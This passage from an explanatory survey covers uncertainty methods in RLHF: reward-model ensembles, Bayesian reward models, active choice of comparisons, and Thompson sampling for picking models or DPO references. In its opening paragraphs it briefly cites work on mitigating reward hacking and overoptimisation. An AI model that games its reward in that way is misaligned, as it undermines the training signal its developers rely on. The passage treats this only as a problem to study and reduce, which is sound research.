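Several recent methods do not rely on disagreement among ensemble members alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features are unlike those of the original model's answers. This penalty can apply even where all members agree, which is where Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles overconfident. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the reward from a few non-negative hidden factors and approximate a posterior over them. They aim to keep length and style from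 driving the score, and report much less overoptimisation than with standard reward models.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards both where the reward model is uncertain and where the human labellers disagreed. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends only the uncertain comparisons to a stronger language model, which costs more per judgement.

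An ensemble can require only modest computing resources. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three output heads performed about as well as three separate reward models. The choice of initial network may matter more than the method of measuring uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) suggests that most earlier work would have done better by starting from networks already tuned for reward modelling instead of general pretrained ones.

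### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer who is still collecting feedback can use uncertainty in the opposite way, by asking people to compare answers that the reward models disagree about. For answers A and B above, the five models' probabilities that a person would prefer B are 0.73, 0.88, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.12. By the entropy calculation used earlier for ensembles, one person's choice between A and B would provide about 0.23 bits of information about which model is right.

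According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 version of reinforcement learning from human feedback already selected the comparisons on which an ensemble disagreed most, though the paper calls this a crude approximation. But in a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, cited by Afrin and Shihab, choosing comparisons for language reward models this way did no better than choosing at random. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this may be because all the ensemble members came from the same pretrained network.

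Later results are more favourable. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) got its best results from double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward functions from an approximate posterior and selects the best answer under each for comparison. This method needed far fewer comparisons than one that ignored uncertainty.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of conventional training on 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, they expect a thousandfold reduction at a million labels. Better-chosen comparisons explain only part of the tenfold reduction, because the method also updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive and adds a small positive amount to every training signal.

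Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, argue that double Thompson sampling chooses the wrong pairs for training because it tends to select two good answers, while a language model may learn more from a clear difference in quality. Their version takes the best answer under one draw and the worst under another. Choosing among answers from 30 language models, their system needed as little as one sixth of the labelled data to match or beat data sets made by fixed rules. A language model supplied the labels, so the experiment does not test whether the same choices would work as well with labels from human judges.

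### Thompson sampling inside current systems

Other developers have used Thompson sampling to choose between language models. The automated search for problem-solving programs by Verma and colleagues, described earlier, has four language models as its arms. Their own method uses an index with an exploration bonus, but they also tested Thompson sampling with a normal-inverse-gamma posterior for each model, the same kind of belief as the commuter's about travel times. The reward was the amount by which a new program beat the median of the best programs so far, or zero if it did not. The table shows the final results on three problems, where lower is better:

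| Rule | Travelling salesman | Vehicle routing | Bin packing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.243 | 10.851 | 2.071 | 6.378 |
| Upper confidence bound | 6.194 | 10.896 | 1.640 | 6.243 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.294 | 10.861 | 2.398 | 6.517 |
| Verma and colleagues' index | 6.233 | 10.685 | 1.483 | 6.134 |

Thompson sampling had the worst average, behind even random choice. Most of the gap between the two comes from bin packing, where the results of random choice varied widely over only three runs, so their ranking is uncertain. The reward was also a poor fit for Thompson sampling. Once the search slows down, almost every reward is zero, so the posteriors for all four models settle near zero whichever model is best. And because the aim was to find one excellent program, a model that usually fails but occasionally makes a breakthrough could be more valuable than one with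 a higher average reward.

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, while keeping it close to a reference model. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) used Thompson sampling with Beta posteriors to pick one of seven candidate reference models for each small batch of data. They counted a success if accuracy on a sample of held-out comparisons improved after the training step.

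Thompson sampling beat the existing way of mixing references, but one of the paper's simpler rules, which weighted each reference by its accuracy on held-out data, did better. Six of the seven references also beat Thompson sampling when used alone throughout. In at least 30 to 40% of batches, accuracy did not change, which counted as a failure.

Training also left little time to learn. On one data set, it lasted about 100 batches, or 14 per reference on average. The priors were Beta(5,5) or Beta(10,10), which carry as much weight as 10 or 20 batches. Even at the end, the posterior for a typical reference would have had a standard deviation of about 0.1, too wide to separate references of similar quality.

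### Do language models explore as if they had a posterior?

A bandit problem can directly test whether a language model explores as Thompson sampling does. In the earlier example with three arms, Thompson sampling gives 18% of the pulls to the arm with only five results. A language model that explored this way, given the same records many times, should choose the arms in about the same proportions as Thompson sampling does, and those proportions should change with the posterior after each new result. Random variation in the model's output is not enough to show this kind of exploration, because it need not fade as evidence accumulates.

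The evidence from older models is mostly negative. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues described bandit problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and let them choose the arms. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was told to reason step by step and given a summary of each arm's results. In many other runs, the model stopped trying the best arm early and never returned to it. Arumugam and Griffiths's agent, which used language models to imitate posterior sampling, was also nearly greedy on a five-armed bandit unless they raised the temperature.

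These results suggest that the older models were better at using a summary of the evidence than at keeping one. They do not show how current models explore. Even a model that passed the test might be following some other rule that produces similar choices. A developer who needs dependable exploration can therefore keep the counts in ordinary software and let the language model carry out the chosen action.
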